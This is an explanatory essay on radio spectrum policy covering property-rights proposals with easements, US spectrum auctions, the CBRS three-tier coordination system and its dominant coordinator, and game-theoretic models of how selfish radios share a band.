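Under their plan, a person or company could buy, sell or lease a frequency in a given area and transmit on it at any time, within technical limits, without interference from others. The property would carry an easement, a right for other people to use it in a limited way. Anyone could transmit on the frequency without asking or paying, as long as this did not meaningfully interfere with the owner. They compare the arrangement to air travel, in which a homeowner can't charge an aircraft for passing overhead, but the pilot must stay high enough not to be a nuisance.

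The easement would cover both underlays and overlays. Ultra-wideband devices could transmit at any time below the noise level, and "agile" radios, which correspond to the sensing type of cognitive radio, could use a frequency until its owner returned. Both would broadcast a unique identifier. Owners would monitor their frequencies and record violations. Faulhaber and Farber imagined fines like those for traffic offences, which collection agencies would handle.

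Faulhaber and Farber also considered full ownership without an easement, where every user would have to pay. Owners would broadcast their prices, and agile radios would choose the cheapest frequency. Agencies would collect the tiny payments, as the music associations BMI and ASCAP do when radio stations play songs. Faulhaber and Farber thought this feasible for agile radios, which need only some owners to agree. An ultra-wideband device crosses hundreds of owners' frequencies at once, so it needs every owner's consent. If there are 200 owners and each has a 99 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all agree is only about 13 per cent. Any owner can also hold out for a larger payment, because the device is useless without its consent. Economists call this a tragedy of the anticommons, and it is the main reason Faulhaber and Farber preferred the easement.

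Faulhaber and Farber expected the easement to fall between a commons and full ownership on cost. They expected payments and contracts to cost least in a commons and most under full ownership. For disputes they expected the reverse, because courts know how to handle property.

Faulhaber and Farber presented the plan as a reconciliation because it seemed to give each side what it most wanted. Economists would get frequencies that owners could trade and put to any use, and engineers would get a commons at every frequency for devices that caused no interference. They also predicted that the two parts would matter at different times. A market would first release so much idle spectrum that some of it would cost almost nothing. Later, as new uses filled the bands, agile radios would have fewer free frequencies to use, and people who needed reliable service would pay owners for it.

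Supporters of open access had asked for more than this easement. Benjamin sees much merit in it but considers it inconsistent with their proposals. A user under the easement must always yield to the owner, whereas a Wi-Fi user has the same standing as the neighbours. In a city where owners transmit all day, the agile half of the easement might be of very little use.

### The burden on detecting interference

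Under an ordinary exclusive licence, anyone who transmits in the band without permission breaks the rules. Under the easement, they break the rules only if they interfere with the owner's reception, so someone has to define interference and detect it, often within a fraction of a second.

Faulhaber and Farber acknowledge that the definition needs care, and cite the intense dispute at the FCC over how much power ultra-wideband devices should be allowed. The earlier example of a 20-megahertz channel, with 15 units of signal and one of noise, shows the difficulty. A device that adds 1 per cent to the noise lowers the link's rate from 80 megabits per second to 79.7, which nobody would call meaningful. A hundred such devices double the noise and lower the rate to about 62. If the rule is applied to each device separately, all hundred are lawful and the owner still loses more than a fifth of the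 data rate.

A different problem for agile radios is knowing when to leave the owner's frequency. Faulhaber and Farber suggest one microsecond as a possible time limit for leaving. A radio signal travels 300 metres in that time, so a device farther from the owner's transmitter could not comply even with perfect equipment. Mitola's pooling radio would have transmitted for 20 milliseconds between pauses to listen, which is 20,000 times as long. A longer limit would be practical, but the owner would lose the start of each transmission. In a footnote, Faulhaber and Farber concede that listening first may not prevent all interference and that radios may need permission to transmit. That would bring the plan close to central coordination. The FCC has since auctioned licences in a shared 3.5 GHz band that works this way.

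The owner has to identify the device responsible for the interference. An identifier makes that possible only if the device transmits the correct one and the owner's equipment can read it through the interference. Faulhaber later worried about radios that nobody could trace. If owners can't catch violators, the easement becomes a general permission to interfere, and the property right loses much of its value. But rules that treat every doubtful signal as interference would eliminate the commons.

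### US auctions from 2025 to 2027

US policy has adopted much of Coase's proposal, but slowly and selectively. Benjamin recounts that when Coase presented it to the FCC, a commissioner first asked whether it was "all a big joke". Congress authorised auctions for some licences in 1993 and required them for most bands in 1997. Noam concludes in *The Economists' Contribution to Radio Spectrum Access* (2012) that governments around the world took up auctions mainly to raise money. They were much less willing to grant full property rights.

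The FCC's authority to hold auctions lapsed in 2023. Congress restored it in the 2025 budget law and required the agency to sell at least 800 megahertz by 2034 (Neenan, *AWS-3 Auction Concludes With Bids Totalling $3.5 billion*, 2026). Congress separately authorised the first sale after the lapse, of licences in the AWS-3 mobile bands. Bidding ended on June 23, 2026. Seven bidders won all 200 licences for $3.57 billion (FCC, *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes*, 2026). The agency had issued 199 of them by late August (FCC, *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau Grants Auction 113 Licenses*, 2026).

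The sale put idle spectrum on the market, but the spectrum was idle partly because of the auction system. Converge Digest's *FCC AWS-3 Auction Generates $3.5B, Returns 200 Licenses to Commercial Use* (2026) explains that the licences came from defaults and withdrawn bids in the original 2014 auction and that the FCC had held them for more than a decade. A private owner could have resold or leased them without waiting for Congress. The use of the proceeds also fits Noam's view of governments' motives. Up to $3.3 billion will reimburse phone companies for removing equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, according to Fierce Network's *AWS-3 auction concludes, topping $3.5B*.

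Most of the money came from Verizon, which Telecompetitor's *FCC Announces Winners of Its Recent Spectrum Auction* lists at $3.16 billion for 82 licences, ahead of T-Mobile at $278 million for 102 and AT&T at $121 million for 10. Together the three paid 99.7 per cent of the total. They may well be best able to use these frequencies, since they already operate in the AWS-3 bands. But a bid measures expected profit, which is not the same as value to the public. Noam points out that companies with few competitors can afford high bids because they can keep their prices high, and that large upfront payments exclude small firms and non-profit groups. Winners may also overestimate a licence's value. In Germany, several winners could not pay for their third-generation mobile licences, which sold years later for a quarter of the original bids.

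The next sale is larger and covers the upper C-band, which satellite operators now use. The FCC settled the schedule in November 2026, and bidding will start on April 27, 2027. Congress had asked for at least 100 megahertz by July 4, 2027, and the agency will sell 160, from 3.98 to 4.14 GHz. The FCC's July notice on the auction lists 3,248 licences, which works out to eight 20-megahertz blocks in each of 406 areas. With the 280 megahertz auctioned in 2020, this will make a continuous 440-megahertz mobile band, according to Telecompaper's *FCC confirms final timetable for Upper-C band spectrum auction*.

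These licences are close to what Coase wanted in some respects. They last 15 years, are renewable and allow any fixed or mobile service that the band's rules permit. But holders must build networks that serve a required share of the population, according to LexBlog's *FCC Adopts Upper C-Band Auction Framework, Seeks Comment on Bidding Procedures* (2026). An outright owner could leave a frequency unused. The FCC also keeps control over who holds the licences. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Adopts Upper C-Band Transition Order* (2026), the agency set no advance limit on how much spectrum one bidder may hold, but will review winners' applications and later trades case by case.

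The larger departure from Coase is that the FCC decided what the upper C-band is for. Faulhaber and Farber endorsed a plan by two FCC staff members, Evan Kwerel and John Williams, for one enormous voluntary auction. Licensees could offer their spectrum, refuse any bid they disliked and keep the full price if they sold. Those who stayed out could not trade for five years. Under this plan, satellite and phone companies would have settled between themselves which frequencies changed hands. In the upper C-band, the FCC instead set the amount of spectrum that would go to mobile networks, and the satellite operators must make room. Neenan (2026), in *FCC Sets Upper C-band Auction Schedule*, reports that the operators put the cost of moving at $4.33 billion. The auction will determine only which companies get the mobile licences.

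## The case for central coordination, as tried in the US 3.5 GHz band

In the upper C-band, the FCC is moving satellite operators to make room for mobile licences, at a cost of billions of dollars. Supporters of central coordination would instead leave incumbents where they are and let newcomers share the band. The newcomers' radios would need permission from a central coordinator before transmitting.

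### The cost of clearing federal bands

The best-known argument for such a system is *Realizing the Full Potential of Government-Held Spectrum to Spur Economic Growth* (2012), a report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). The council's members in 2012 included Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google, which later built the first prototype coordinator.

PCAST argued that the government could not keep moving federal users out of bands and auctioning the spectrum. NTIA had estimated that clearing one 95 MHz band would take ten years and cost $18 billion. PCAST also thought such auctions earned less than they seemed to. A 2006 auction raised $13.7 billion for 90 MHz, but only half of that spectrum had been federal, and the agencies needed $1.5 billion to move out. The federal half brought in a net $5.35 billion, for licences that typically last ten years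 or more.

The revenue forecast soon looked too gloomy. In the AWS-3 auction that began in 2014, companies bid more than $40 billion for 65 megahertz, 25 of which came from the band that NTIA's estimate covered. The delay and the disruption to military users are better reasons to look for an alternative.

PCAST wanted sharing to be the norm and asked the President to find 1,000 megahertz of federal spectrum for it. A "Spectrum Access System" would register users and send them the conditions of use. Federal users would have first priority. Registered licensees would come second and might pay for some assurance of quality. Anyone else could use whatever both groups left idle at a given time and place. PCAST compared this to a highway, where all vehicles share the lanes but give way in an emergency.

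According to PCAST, the new approach could multiply the effective capacity of the spectrum by 1,000. That gain depends on redesigning radio systems as well as the rules, so it is a poor guide to what a coordinator could add to existing networks. PCAST also cautioned that federal agencies would need confidence that sharing would not cause harmful interference, and that companies would need access reliable enough to build a business on. It proposed starting with a radar band at 3.55–3.65 GHz.

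### Peha's typology of sharing

Peha sorts sharing arrangements by two features. Users may be equals, as in a Wi-Fi band, or some may rank above others, as a television station ranks above the devices that use its empty channels. Their devices may cooperate by exchanging messages, or merely coexist, detecting each other at most as interference. Peha also distinguishes between bands that a regulator manages directly and bands where it delegates much of the job to a licence holder.

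Central coordination is a form of cooperation in which radios communicate with a coordinator instead of each other. This avoids some of the difficulties Peha finds in cooperation. Two radios that interfere at a receiver between them may be unable to detect each other, but both can reach a coordinator over the internet. The coordinator can also protect old equipment that can't use a new protocol, as long as it has the equipment's location. But every new device must use the coordinator's protocol, and Peha warns that this kind of uniformity can slow innovation.

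Like Werbach, Peha considers such choices hard to reverse. Opening empty television channels to unlicensed devices, for example, rules out licensing those channels to somebody else for many years.

The US system at 3.5 GHz ranks its users, but private companies authorised by the FCC manage it, rather than regulators or licence holders. The system also absorbed an earlier experiment at 3.65–3.70 GHz, where the FCC had issued an unlimited number of non-exclusive licences and required radios to take turns through a contention procedure. Those 50 megahertz are now the top third of the coordinated band.

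### Three tiers in one band

The Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS) covers 150 megahertz, from 3.55 to 3.70 GHz. The FCC adopted its rules in 2015, creating three tiers of users (eCFR, *Citizens Broadband Radio Service*, 2015).

| Tier | Users | Frequencies | Protection from interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents | Federal users, mainly naval radar, and registered satellite earth stations | Their existing frequencies | From both tiers below |
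| Priority access | Holders of licences won at auction | 10-megahertz channels in the lower 100 megahertz, at most seven per county | From other priority users and the free tier |
| General authorised access | Anyone eligible who has certified equipment | All 150 megahertz, where the tiers above leave room | None |

A priority licence lasts ten years and covers one county. It differs from the property that Faulhaber and Farber had in mind, because the holder has a right to 10 megahertz of spectrum but not to a particular channel. The coordinator picks the channel and may move the holder to another, for instance to protect a radar.

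The holder also can't keep others off the channel where it has no service. Around each of the holder's active base stations, the coordinator draws a line where the signal should have weakened to −96 dBm, about a quarter of a trillionth of a watt. Free users may transmit outside that line, but their signals and those of any other users must together stay below −80 dBm at every point inside it. This protection is looser than "priority" suggests, since the interference permitted at the line is about 40 times as strong as the holder's signal there.

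The system allows some of the bargaining that Coase wanted. Priority holders can agree on a different interference limit, and a satellite station can accept more interference from a particular user. The coordinator enforces these agreements.

Users of the free tier have no protection from each other. Under the rules, operators of higher-powered stations in this tier must cooperate in choosing frequencies and settle interference problems between themselves, with some help from the coordinator. Central coordination therefore settles conflicts between tiers much more firmly than conflicts within the free tier, where users are equals, as in an unlicensed band.

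### How a radio gets permission

Only base stations communicate with the coordinator. Before it first transmits, a station registers its position, to within 50 metres horizontally and 3 metres vertically, along with its antenna height, serial number, owner's contact details and requested tier. A high-power outdoor station needs a professional installer, who must also report the antenna's direction, tilt and beamwidth. The coordinator checks that the FCC has certified the model, then calculates which channels the station may use and at what power. The maximum power, including the antenna's focusing effect, is 1 watt per 10 megahertz for the low-power class and 50 watts for the high-power class.

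Even with permission to transmit, a station must change its frequency or power, or stop transmitting, within 60 seconds of being told to. Phones and other user devices may transmit only while they can decode an authorisation signal from a base station, and must obey that station's instructions within 10 seconds.

The Navy's radars need a different method, because a public database can't list the positions of warships. Private companies run sensors along the coast to detect radar signals. The rules forbid unnecessary connections to military databases and the storage of information on the movement of federal systems. When a sensor detects a radar, it activates a "dynamic protection area", and the coordinator has 300 seconds to confirm that the affected stations have stopped or moved to another frequency. A station may take 60 seconds to do this, which leaves the coordinator about four minutes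 for its own work. This arrangement still relies on sensing, but it needs a limited number of specialised sensors rather than a good detector in every radio.

If a sensor cannot detect whether a radar is present, the system must assume that one is. In July 2026, Tropical Storm Bertha approached the coast of Alabama and the Florida Panhandle, and the coordinator Federated Wireless expected power cuts to disable its sensors. According to the FCC's *Federated Wireless, Inc. Expedited Request for Emergency Waiver* (2026), Federated estimated that automatic protection could affect about 60,000 stations and disconnect millions of customers, some of whom would need the service for news of the storm. The FCC let Federated treat seven protection areas as inactive while the sensors were out of contact, provided it activated them immediately if the military or a federal agency asked.

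The FCC cited 16 similar waivers since September 2022. The cautious default is good for the Navy but so disruptive for everyone else that the agency has repeatedly suspended it in bad weather. During a waiver, someone in government has to ask for protection, which the sensors were supposed to make unnecessary. Federated filed its July request on the day forecasters expected the storm to make landfall, and the FCC approved it two days later.

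### Keeping rival coordinators consistent

The FCC authorised several coordinators so that users would have a choice, but the coordinators can't work independently because the −80 dBm limit, which equals 10 trillionths of a watt, applies to the combined power from all stations. Suppose stations under one coordinator contribute 8 trillionths at some point and stations under another contribute 7. Each coordinator's total would be within the limit, but the sum would exceed it by 50%.

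The rules therefore require coordinators to share the information they need to avoid conflicting assignments, and to draw the same protection lines. In practice, they exchange a file that Muller (2024), in *CBRS By the Numbers*, calls a "full activity dump". It identifies each station and gives details such as its certification number and antenna direction, in a format from the Wireless Innovation Forum, an industry group.

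As a result, rivals hold technical data on each other's customers. They also have little scope to compete on how much spectrum they can find, because their calculations have to agree. They can compete on price, customer service and tools that help operators plan their networks.

### Use of the band since 2021

The most complete figures come from the federal government. Boulware and Romaniello, in *An Analysis of Aggregate CBRS SAS Data*, counted 400,403 active stations on July 1, 2024, up from about 130,000 in April 2021. Two-thirds were in rural areas. About 83 per cent of US counties used at least one of the 15 channels, and 41 per cent used all of them. During 2023, operators added more stations in counties subject to coastal protection than elsewhere, which suggests that the chance of interruption by radar had not deterred them.

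Growth seems to have slowed since then. In March 2026, Senators Lujan and Fischer (2026) put the number of active stations at over 422,000. *Google Exiting CBRS Spectrum Management* (Neenan, 2026) cites a June figure of more than 442,000 from a report commissioned by supporters of the band. If these sources count stations in the same way, the total tripled in roughly the first three years and then grew by about 10 per cent in the next two.

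Nearly all stations use the free tier. New America's *The Indispensable Spectrum* (2026) analysed data from one of the coordinators. Its main result is that 96.3 per cent of stations used free access in July 2026 (reported in Neenan, 2026, *Citizens Broadband Radio Users Depend on Free Tier, New America Says*). Some of these stations may also hold permissions in the other tier, since a station can hold both. In the 2024 federal data, 94.9 per cent of stations had a free-tier permission, but only 71.4 per cent relied on the free tier alone.

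Priority licences therefore matter more than the headline figure suggests. According to NTIA's *CBSD Statistics*, the number of stations that relied only on free access rose by 120 per cent between April 2021 and July 2024, to 285,721. The number with a priority permission grew faster from a lower base, from 22,138 in July 2021 to 114,682 three years later. Most of these stations also used free access, probably because it gave them more spectrum at no extra licence cost.

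Much less public evidence exists on interference to the radars, the agencies' main concern. In 2024 a federal testing programme drew up a plan to measure it, described in NIST's *NASCTN CBRS SEA Task 1 Test Plan Community Briefing* (2024). Engineers would record emissions near at least two coastal protection areas, with protection active and inactive, to find out how quickly stations cleared the band and whether background emissions rose over the years. Outsiders would struggle to check this themselves, because the system is designed not to keep a record of where the radars were.

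Federated Wireless (2025) announced that it had provided uninterrupted and interference-free service from the start of 2024 to March 2025. This is the company's own claim about its customers, and it does not cover the Navy's experience. The FCC granted Federated five storm waivers during 2024, without which its record might have been worse.

### Higher power or a new auction

The large mobile carriers want to change the band's rules. *Sharing Without Daring* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, attributes the dispute to different business models. Carriers sell reliable, high-capacity service over wide areas and want exclusive licences. Cable companies and firms that build private networks on their own sites prefer coordinated sharing at lower power.

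The carriers argue that CBRS wastes frequencies that are very well suited to mobile networks. *Relax Power Limits, But Don't Move CBRS Users, FCC Told* (Foretek, 2025) reports that AT&T told the FCC the band sees "low demand". Higher power would make the band more useful to the carriers by letting each mast cover more ground. If signals fade with the cube of distance, a mast with ten times the power reaches about 2.2 times as far and covers about 4.6 times the area, so a rural network would need far fewer masts.

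Federal rules for CBRS could still change. Congress did not exempt the band when it ordered the FCC to auction 800 megahertz of spectrum, according to Broadband Breakfast (2026), and the upper C-band sale will supply only 160 megahertz of that total. The FCC also asked about higher power limits in a proceeding that began with its *Promoting Investment in the 3550–3700 MHz Band* (2024) and was still open in May 2026.

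Current users reply that interference would also spread over 4.6 times the area. Andy Clegg, a former Google engineer who helped create the system, makes two objections in Broadband Breakfast's *CBRS Proponents Reiterate Opposition to Higher Power*. He says higher power would enlarge the zones around radars and priority stations from which free users may have to withdraw. It would also cause interference between neighbouring channels, which Clegg says the coordinators have no means of handling. The rules limit how much power may leak into a neighbouring channel and set how much of it priority holders must accept, so the second objection applies mainly to the coordination software.

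*Don't let big carriers wreck America's most innovative spectrum band*, a Washington Examiner opinion article on the users' side, describes interference at Amplex, an internet provider near the Canadian border. High-power Canadian transmitters up to 200 kilometres away have repeatedly cut off half or more of the customers on affected Amplex stations. The case shows how far such interference can travel, but the American coordinators have no control over Canadian transmitters. It is therefore weaker evidence about high-power stations that would need those coordinators' permission.

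Many of these users have built networks around the existing rules. According to supporters cited by Neenan, 75 per cent of the country's 1,580 private 5G networks use CBRS, including those of manufacturers such as John Deere and BMW. Lujan and Fischer asked the FCC to keep the present rules and power levels for the sake of rural and tribal broadband, military readiness and American manufacturing.

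A count of stations can't show whether the band is underused, because it gives a mast that serves a whole valley the same weight as an indoor unit that carries hardly any traffic. All 15 channels are in use in 41 per cent of counties, which is hard to reconcile with "low demand", although a single station may be enough for a channel to count as in use. An adviser to the FCC's chairman has called for quantitative measures of the band's success, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Carr Advisor Wants More Study on CBRS Usage* (2026). The agency would learn more from the traffic carried and the cost to each user of switching to another band than from the number of stations.

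Coase would have let the carriers show how much they value the band by paying for it, but the design of CBRS makes this difficult. A carrier can hold at most 40 megahertz of priority licences in a county. It can't buy out the free users, because they hold no rights they could sell, and others could take their place the next day. The carriers could bid in a new auction, but their bids would not be set against what the free users would lose. The FCC would have to make that comparison itself before deciding to hold one.

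### Google's exit and the dominance of Federated Wireless

Google stopped accepting customers for its coordination service on June 10, 2026, and will shut it down on June 10, 2027, according to Google Cloud's *Spectrum Access System (SAS) retirement*. Google was one of six companies with FCC authorisation to run such a service. The advocate Michael Calabrese, who worked with Google on the original proposal, told Neenan that the company probably knew from the start that coordination would not be very profitable, especially with several competitors.

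Federated already had 75 per cent of the market in September 2025 and about 85 per cent in June 2026, according to *CBRS Users Should Plan Early for a Spectrum Manager Switch, Federated Says* (Neenan, 2026). Its share may be higher, since Fierce Network's *Google exits CBRS SAS administration business* gives Federated 397,034 stations, which would be about 90 per cent of the supporters' total of 442,000. Google's customers must export their data and register with another coordinator. In December 2026 Federated warned that a rush of late requests could interrupt their service.

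This concentration may be hard to avoid. Sensors and software cost roughly the same however many stations they serve, so the largest coordinator probably has the lowest cost per station. Federated also says it is the only coordinator whose own sensors cover the entire US coast. The rules allow one sensor network to supply several coordinators, but a rival that had to buy sensor data from Federated would find it hard to charge less than Federated does.

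Dependence on one company weakens the case for central coordination but doesn't destroy it. Users lose much of their protection against high fees and poor service, and a technical or financial failure at Federated would affect most of the band. But the FCC can still order a coordinator to change unreasonable fees, requires it to assign frequencies without discrimination, and authorises it for only five years at a time. A coordinator that leaves at the end of its term must hand its records to a successor. Federated also can't keep the band for its own phone service or sell a frequency to the highest bidder, as an owner could, so it is more like a regulated utility than a licence holder. Having fewer coordinators also makes it easier to keep their calculations consistent.

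However, Federated's interests can differ from those of its customers. In 2025, it opposed moving users out of the band but supported more relaxed power limits, although the Open Technology Institute (2024), part of New America, had told the FCC that most users opposed higher power. When a single company holds most of the data about a band, the regulator has few other sources to check that company's claims against.

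### Coordination in the 6 GHz band

A simpler form of coordination operates in the 6 GHz band, where the FCC opened 1,200 megahertz to unlicensed devices in 2020. The main incumbents are microwave links between fixed points. Low-power indoor Wi-Fi routers may transmit without coordination. More powerful outdoor equipment must send its location to an automated frequency coordination system, which looks up nearby links and returns the permitted channels and powers. Because the links don't move, the system can rely on a database and needs no coastal sensors. Users cannot buy priority rights, and Wi-Fi devices share with each other as they do in any unlicensed band.

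Bubley (2026), in *New research shows 6GHz Wi-Fi is growing fast*, finds that Wi-Fi use of the 6 GHz band is growing rapidly in the United States. Europe lags because less of the band is open to Wi-Fi and, in some places, equipment is replaced more slowly. Mobile networks have barely begun to use the band anywhere. The growth in Wi-Fi is good evidence for opening the band but weak evidence for coordination, because indoor routers don't need the coordinator.

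Britain's regulator, Ofcom, has a more difficult task than the FCC. In July 2026 it was trying to balance mobile networks and Wi-Fi in the upper 6 GHz band, according to *Spectrum supercycle* (Blackman, 2026). The FCC has to protect a stationary incumbent from newcomers, whereas mobile networks and Wi-Fi are both new to the upper 6 GHz band and tend to be busy in the same neighbourhoods at the same hours. A list of fixed locations would therefore not be enough to keep them apart.

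### What central control costs

A radio that needs permission to transmit also needs a reliable connection to whoever grants it, and somebody has to pay for the coordinator. The expense is small compared with the price of a mast that serves hundreds of homes, but Peha thinks coordination and licensing for a cordless phone would probably cost far more than the phone itself. This is one reason CBRS registers base stations but not the phones that connect to them, and why the FCC lets indoor routers at 6 GHz transmit without a coordinator's permission.

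A CBRS station may take 60 seconds to carry out an instruction from the coordinator, far too long for the 10-millisecond uses that Benkler had in mind. The coordinator can therefore reassign a channel when a ship arrives or a company switches off a network, but only the radios themselves can react quickly enough to use the short gaps between bursts of data.

The coordinator also has to leave a margin for error, because it predicts most interference instead of measuring it. To protect satellite ground stations receiving at 3.6–3.7 GHz, it adds up the predicted signals from every CBRS station on the same frequency within 150 kilometres. The total must not exceed −129 dBm per megahertz, about a thirtieth of the thermal noise in a receiver at room temperature. The limit is strict because satellite signals are very faint. But if the coordinator underestimates how much hills and buildings weaken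 the signals, it will turn away stations that would have done no harm.

Finally, the coordinator depends on what users tell it. The CBRS rules require each station's registration to be true and complete, but a priority station counts as in use once it has registered and received authorisation, as long as it contacts the coordinator at least once a week. A licence holder could therefore truthfully register a station that carries almost no traffic and still keep free users off the channel.

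Reports of demand would be even harder to trust. Suppose a coordinator divides 60 megahertz between two networks in proportion to the demand they report, and the networks need 20 and 40. If both are honest, each gets what it needs. If the smaller one reports 40, each gets 30, which leaves the smaller network with 10 megahertz to spare and the larger one 10 short. The larger network can recover its 40 by reporting 80, and the smaller one can then double its own report again. Peha found the same escalation among radios that listen before they transmit, though those radios exaggerate their transmissions rather than their needs. A charge for each megahertz would discourage this, but most users came to the band because access was free.

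## How selfish radios share a band when they meet once

A central coordinator is worth having only if radios would share a band badly without one, and game theory can estimate how badly. The simplest case is a single encounter, in which each radio makes one choice and cannot be rewarded or punished for it later. The estimated loss from not coordinating ranges from nothing to almost everything, depending on how strongly the radios interfere and what they are free to choose.

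### The Gaussian interference game

Etkin and colleagues analyse the Gaussian interference game, in which every signal looks like random noise to the receivers it was not meant for. Each player is a link, a transmitter and its receiver, that divides a fixed amount of power among the frequencies in the band. All links choose at the same moment, knowing each other's power and the strength of every path between them. Each maximises its own data rate and treats the other links' signals as noise.

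For the first of two links, the data-rate formula becomes

rate per hertz = average over the band of log₂(1 + p₁ / (1 + c × p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the powers that the two links use at a given frequency, in units that make the noise equal to 1. The cross-gain c compares the path from the other link's transmitter with the path from the receiver's own transmitter. If c is 0.25 and both transmitters use equal power, the interference arrives a quarter as strong as the wanted signal.

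### Water-filling

Water-filling is a link's best response to a given pattern of interference. The link measures the noise plus interference at each frequency, and these measurements form the uneven floor of an imaginary tank. The link then pours its power into the tank like water, which settles at one level. The depth of the water at each frequency is the power the link uses there. Frequencies where the floor rises above the water get no power.

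An extra unit of power raises a link's rate more at frequencies where the total of noise, interference and the link's existing power is lower. The link can therefore raise its rate by moving some power from a frequency it is using to one with a lower total, until the totals are level.

Suppose the noise and the paths are the same at every frequency. If one link spreads its power evenly over the band, the other faces the same level of noise and interference at every frequency, so its best reply is to spread evenly too. Both links spreading evenly over the whole band is therefore always a Nash equilibrium. Etkin and colleagues prove that it is the only equilibrium when the cross-gains at each receiver add up to less than 1. Letting the links choose at random how to spread their power doesn't create any others.

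### A prisoner's dilemma between two links

Suppose each link has a signal-to-noise ratio of 1,000 when it spreads its power over the band, and the cross-gain is 0.25. If the links split the band, each can concentrate its power in its own half, which doubles the ratio there to 2,000 and avoids all interference. If both spread, each receives 250 units of interference. The rates, in bits per second per hertz, are

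both split: ½ × log₂(1 + 2,000) = 5.48

both spread: log₂(1 + 1,000 / (1 + 250)) = 2.32

On a 20-megahertz channel, each link would get about 110 megabits per second by splitting and 46 by spreading.

If the first link keeps to the lower half while the second water-fills, the second link's floor is 501 in the lower half (500 units of interference plus 1 of noise) and 1 in the upper half. Its power raises the water level to 1,251 in both halves, so it uses 750 units in the lower half and 1,250 in the upper. The first link then receives 187.5 units of interference.

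second link: ½ × log₂(1 + 750 / 501) + ½ × log₂(1 + 1,250) = 5.80

first link: ½ × log₂(1 + 2,000 / 188.5) = 1.77

Laufer, Leshem and Messer, in *Game theoretic aspects of distributed spectral coordination with application to DSL networks*, study the same game on telephone lines, where broadband signals leak between copper wires in one cable. They reduce it to two choices, keeping to one's own half or competing by water-filling. With the numbers above, a link's payoffs are:

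| | Other link keeps to its half | Other link competes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to own half | 5.48 | 1.77 |
| Compete | 5.80 | 2.32 |

In both columns, a link does better by competing, yet both links do worse when both compete than when both keep to their halves. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which each of two prisoners gains by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither confessed.

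The links reach the bad outcome quickly. After the second link's move, the first link's best reply is to use 1,062.5 units in the lower half and 937.5 in the upper. Each reply is a quarter as uneven as the one before, so after a few rounds both links use the two halves almost equally.

These links lose more than half their data rate by acting selfishly, and the price of anarchy is at least 2.4. The loss grows with power. Etkin and colleagues point out that the rate from spreading can never exceed log₂ 5, or about 2.32, because the interference grows along with the signal. The rate from splitting grows without limit, so the loss from selfishness can be arbitrarily large.

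### When selfishness does no harm

The same two links have no dilemma if they are far enough apart. In the table, the signal-to-noise ratio stays at 1,000 and only the cross-gain changes. The distances hold if signals fade with the cube of distance and there are no walls.

| Cross-gain | Distance to the interfering transmitter, relative to the receiver's own | Both split | Both spread |
|---|---|---|---|
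| 0.01 | 4.6 times | 5.48 | 6.52 |
| about 0.022 | 3.6 times | 5.48 | 5.48 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 times | 5.48 | 2.32 |
| 1 | equal | 5.48 | 1.00 |

When the cross-gain is below about 0.022, both links get higher rates by spreading their power across the whole band. A rule that made them split the band would lower both rates, because each link would give up half the band to avoid weak interference.

When the cross-gain is between 0.022 and about 0.50, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 0.50, a link limited to the two choices in the earlier table does better to stay in its own half even if the other competes. Laufer and colleagues identify this as a game of chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way. But they note that links free to divide their power in any proportion still end up spreading it for any cross-gain below 1.

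At a cross-gain of 1, splitting the band becomes an equilibrium. Each link has filled its own half to a level of 2,001, and the floor in the other half is also 2,001, so moving power there gains nothing. Spreading power across the whole band is still an equilibrium too, but it gives less than a fifth of the rate, and the links need a convention to settle on splitting instead. When the cross-gain is above 1 and the links reply in turn, any slight unevenness in how they spread their power grows with each reply until they occupy separate halves.

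Walls and power matter as much as distance. A wall that lets through a twentieth of the interfering power would lower a cross-gain of 0.25 to 0.0125, within the harmless range. If lower power cut the signal-to-noise ratio from 1,000 to 10, the harmless range would extend up to about 0.18. Even at 0.25, the weaker links would get 1.95 by spreading, only 11 per cent less than the 2.20 they would get by splitting. These results support the low power limits that regulators usually set for unlicensed bands, although a limit also shortens the distance over which a link works.

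### Strong and weak links

Links with unequal power may not face a dilemma, because the stronger one can gain from the selfish outcome. In one case from Etkin and colleagues, a system like Wi-Fi has ten times the power of a system like Bluetooth. Their signal-to-noise ratios are 10 and 1, and both cross-gains are 1.1. If they split the band equally, the strong system gets 2.20 and the weak one 0.79. If both spread their power across the whole band, the strong system gets 2.53 and the weak one only 0.12.

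The strong system therefore has no selfish reason to agree to an equal split. Laufer and colleagues call a similar case the "Bully" game. In their example, a strong telephone line can use two frequency bands, but a weak line can use only one of them. A "polite bully" would put as much power as possible into the band the weak line can't use, and so could cause less interference without lowering its own data rate. Water-filling does not produce this behavior because the calculation leaves out the effect on the other line.

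### Competition between whole networks

Neighbouring radios often belong to the same company or run the same software, so they may cooperate with each other while competing with outsiders. Grokop and Tse (2008), in *Spectrum Sharing between Wireless Networks*, model two such groups in one band, each a network of many randomly placed links that always have data to send. Each network chooses the probability with which each of its links transmits in a time slot, and its payoff is the average data rate of its links.

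The outcome depends on the path-loss exponent α, which measures how quickly a signal weakens with distance and also appears in Nekovee's formula. Doubling the distance divides a signal's power by 8 if α is 3 and by 32 if α is 5. The exponent is 2 in empty space and usually higher among buildings. To keep the mathematics manageable, the theory includes interference only from the nearest active transmitter.

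A network that transmits more often gains airtime in proportion, but interference makes each transmission carry less data. When α is below 4, the extra airtime outweighs this loss until one network transmits much more densely than the other. Each network therefore tries to transmit more densely than its rival, and this escalation stops only when the sparser network is transmitting all the time. In crowded networks, the denser one also transmits all the time unless it has more than 2/(α − 2) times as many links as its rival (twice as many when α = 3).

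When α is above 4, a transmission's success depends largely on whether an interferer is closer to the receiver than the intended transmitter is. If a rival network transmits densely, a network then gains by transmitting less densely, because it can send a lot of data whenever none of the rival's nearby transmitters are active. If both networks have enough links, they settle at the same moderate density, which doesn't change as they add more links.

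Grokop and Tse describe this second equilibrium as near-cooperative, but their own formulas suggest that this is too generous. The next table lists the total number of simultaneous transmissions by both networks inside a circle whose radius is the length of one link.

| Path-loss exponent | Transmissions at equilibrium | Transmissions under full cooperation | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 3.6 | 0.46 | 2.8 |
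| 5 | 2.5 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 0.40 | 2.0 |

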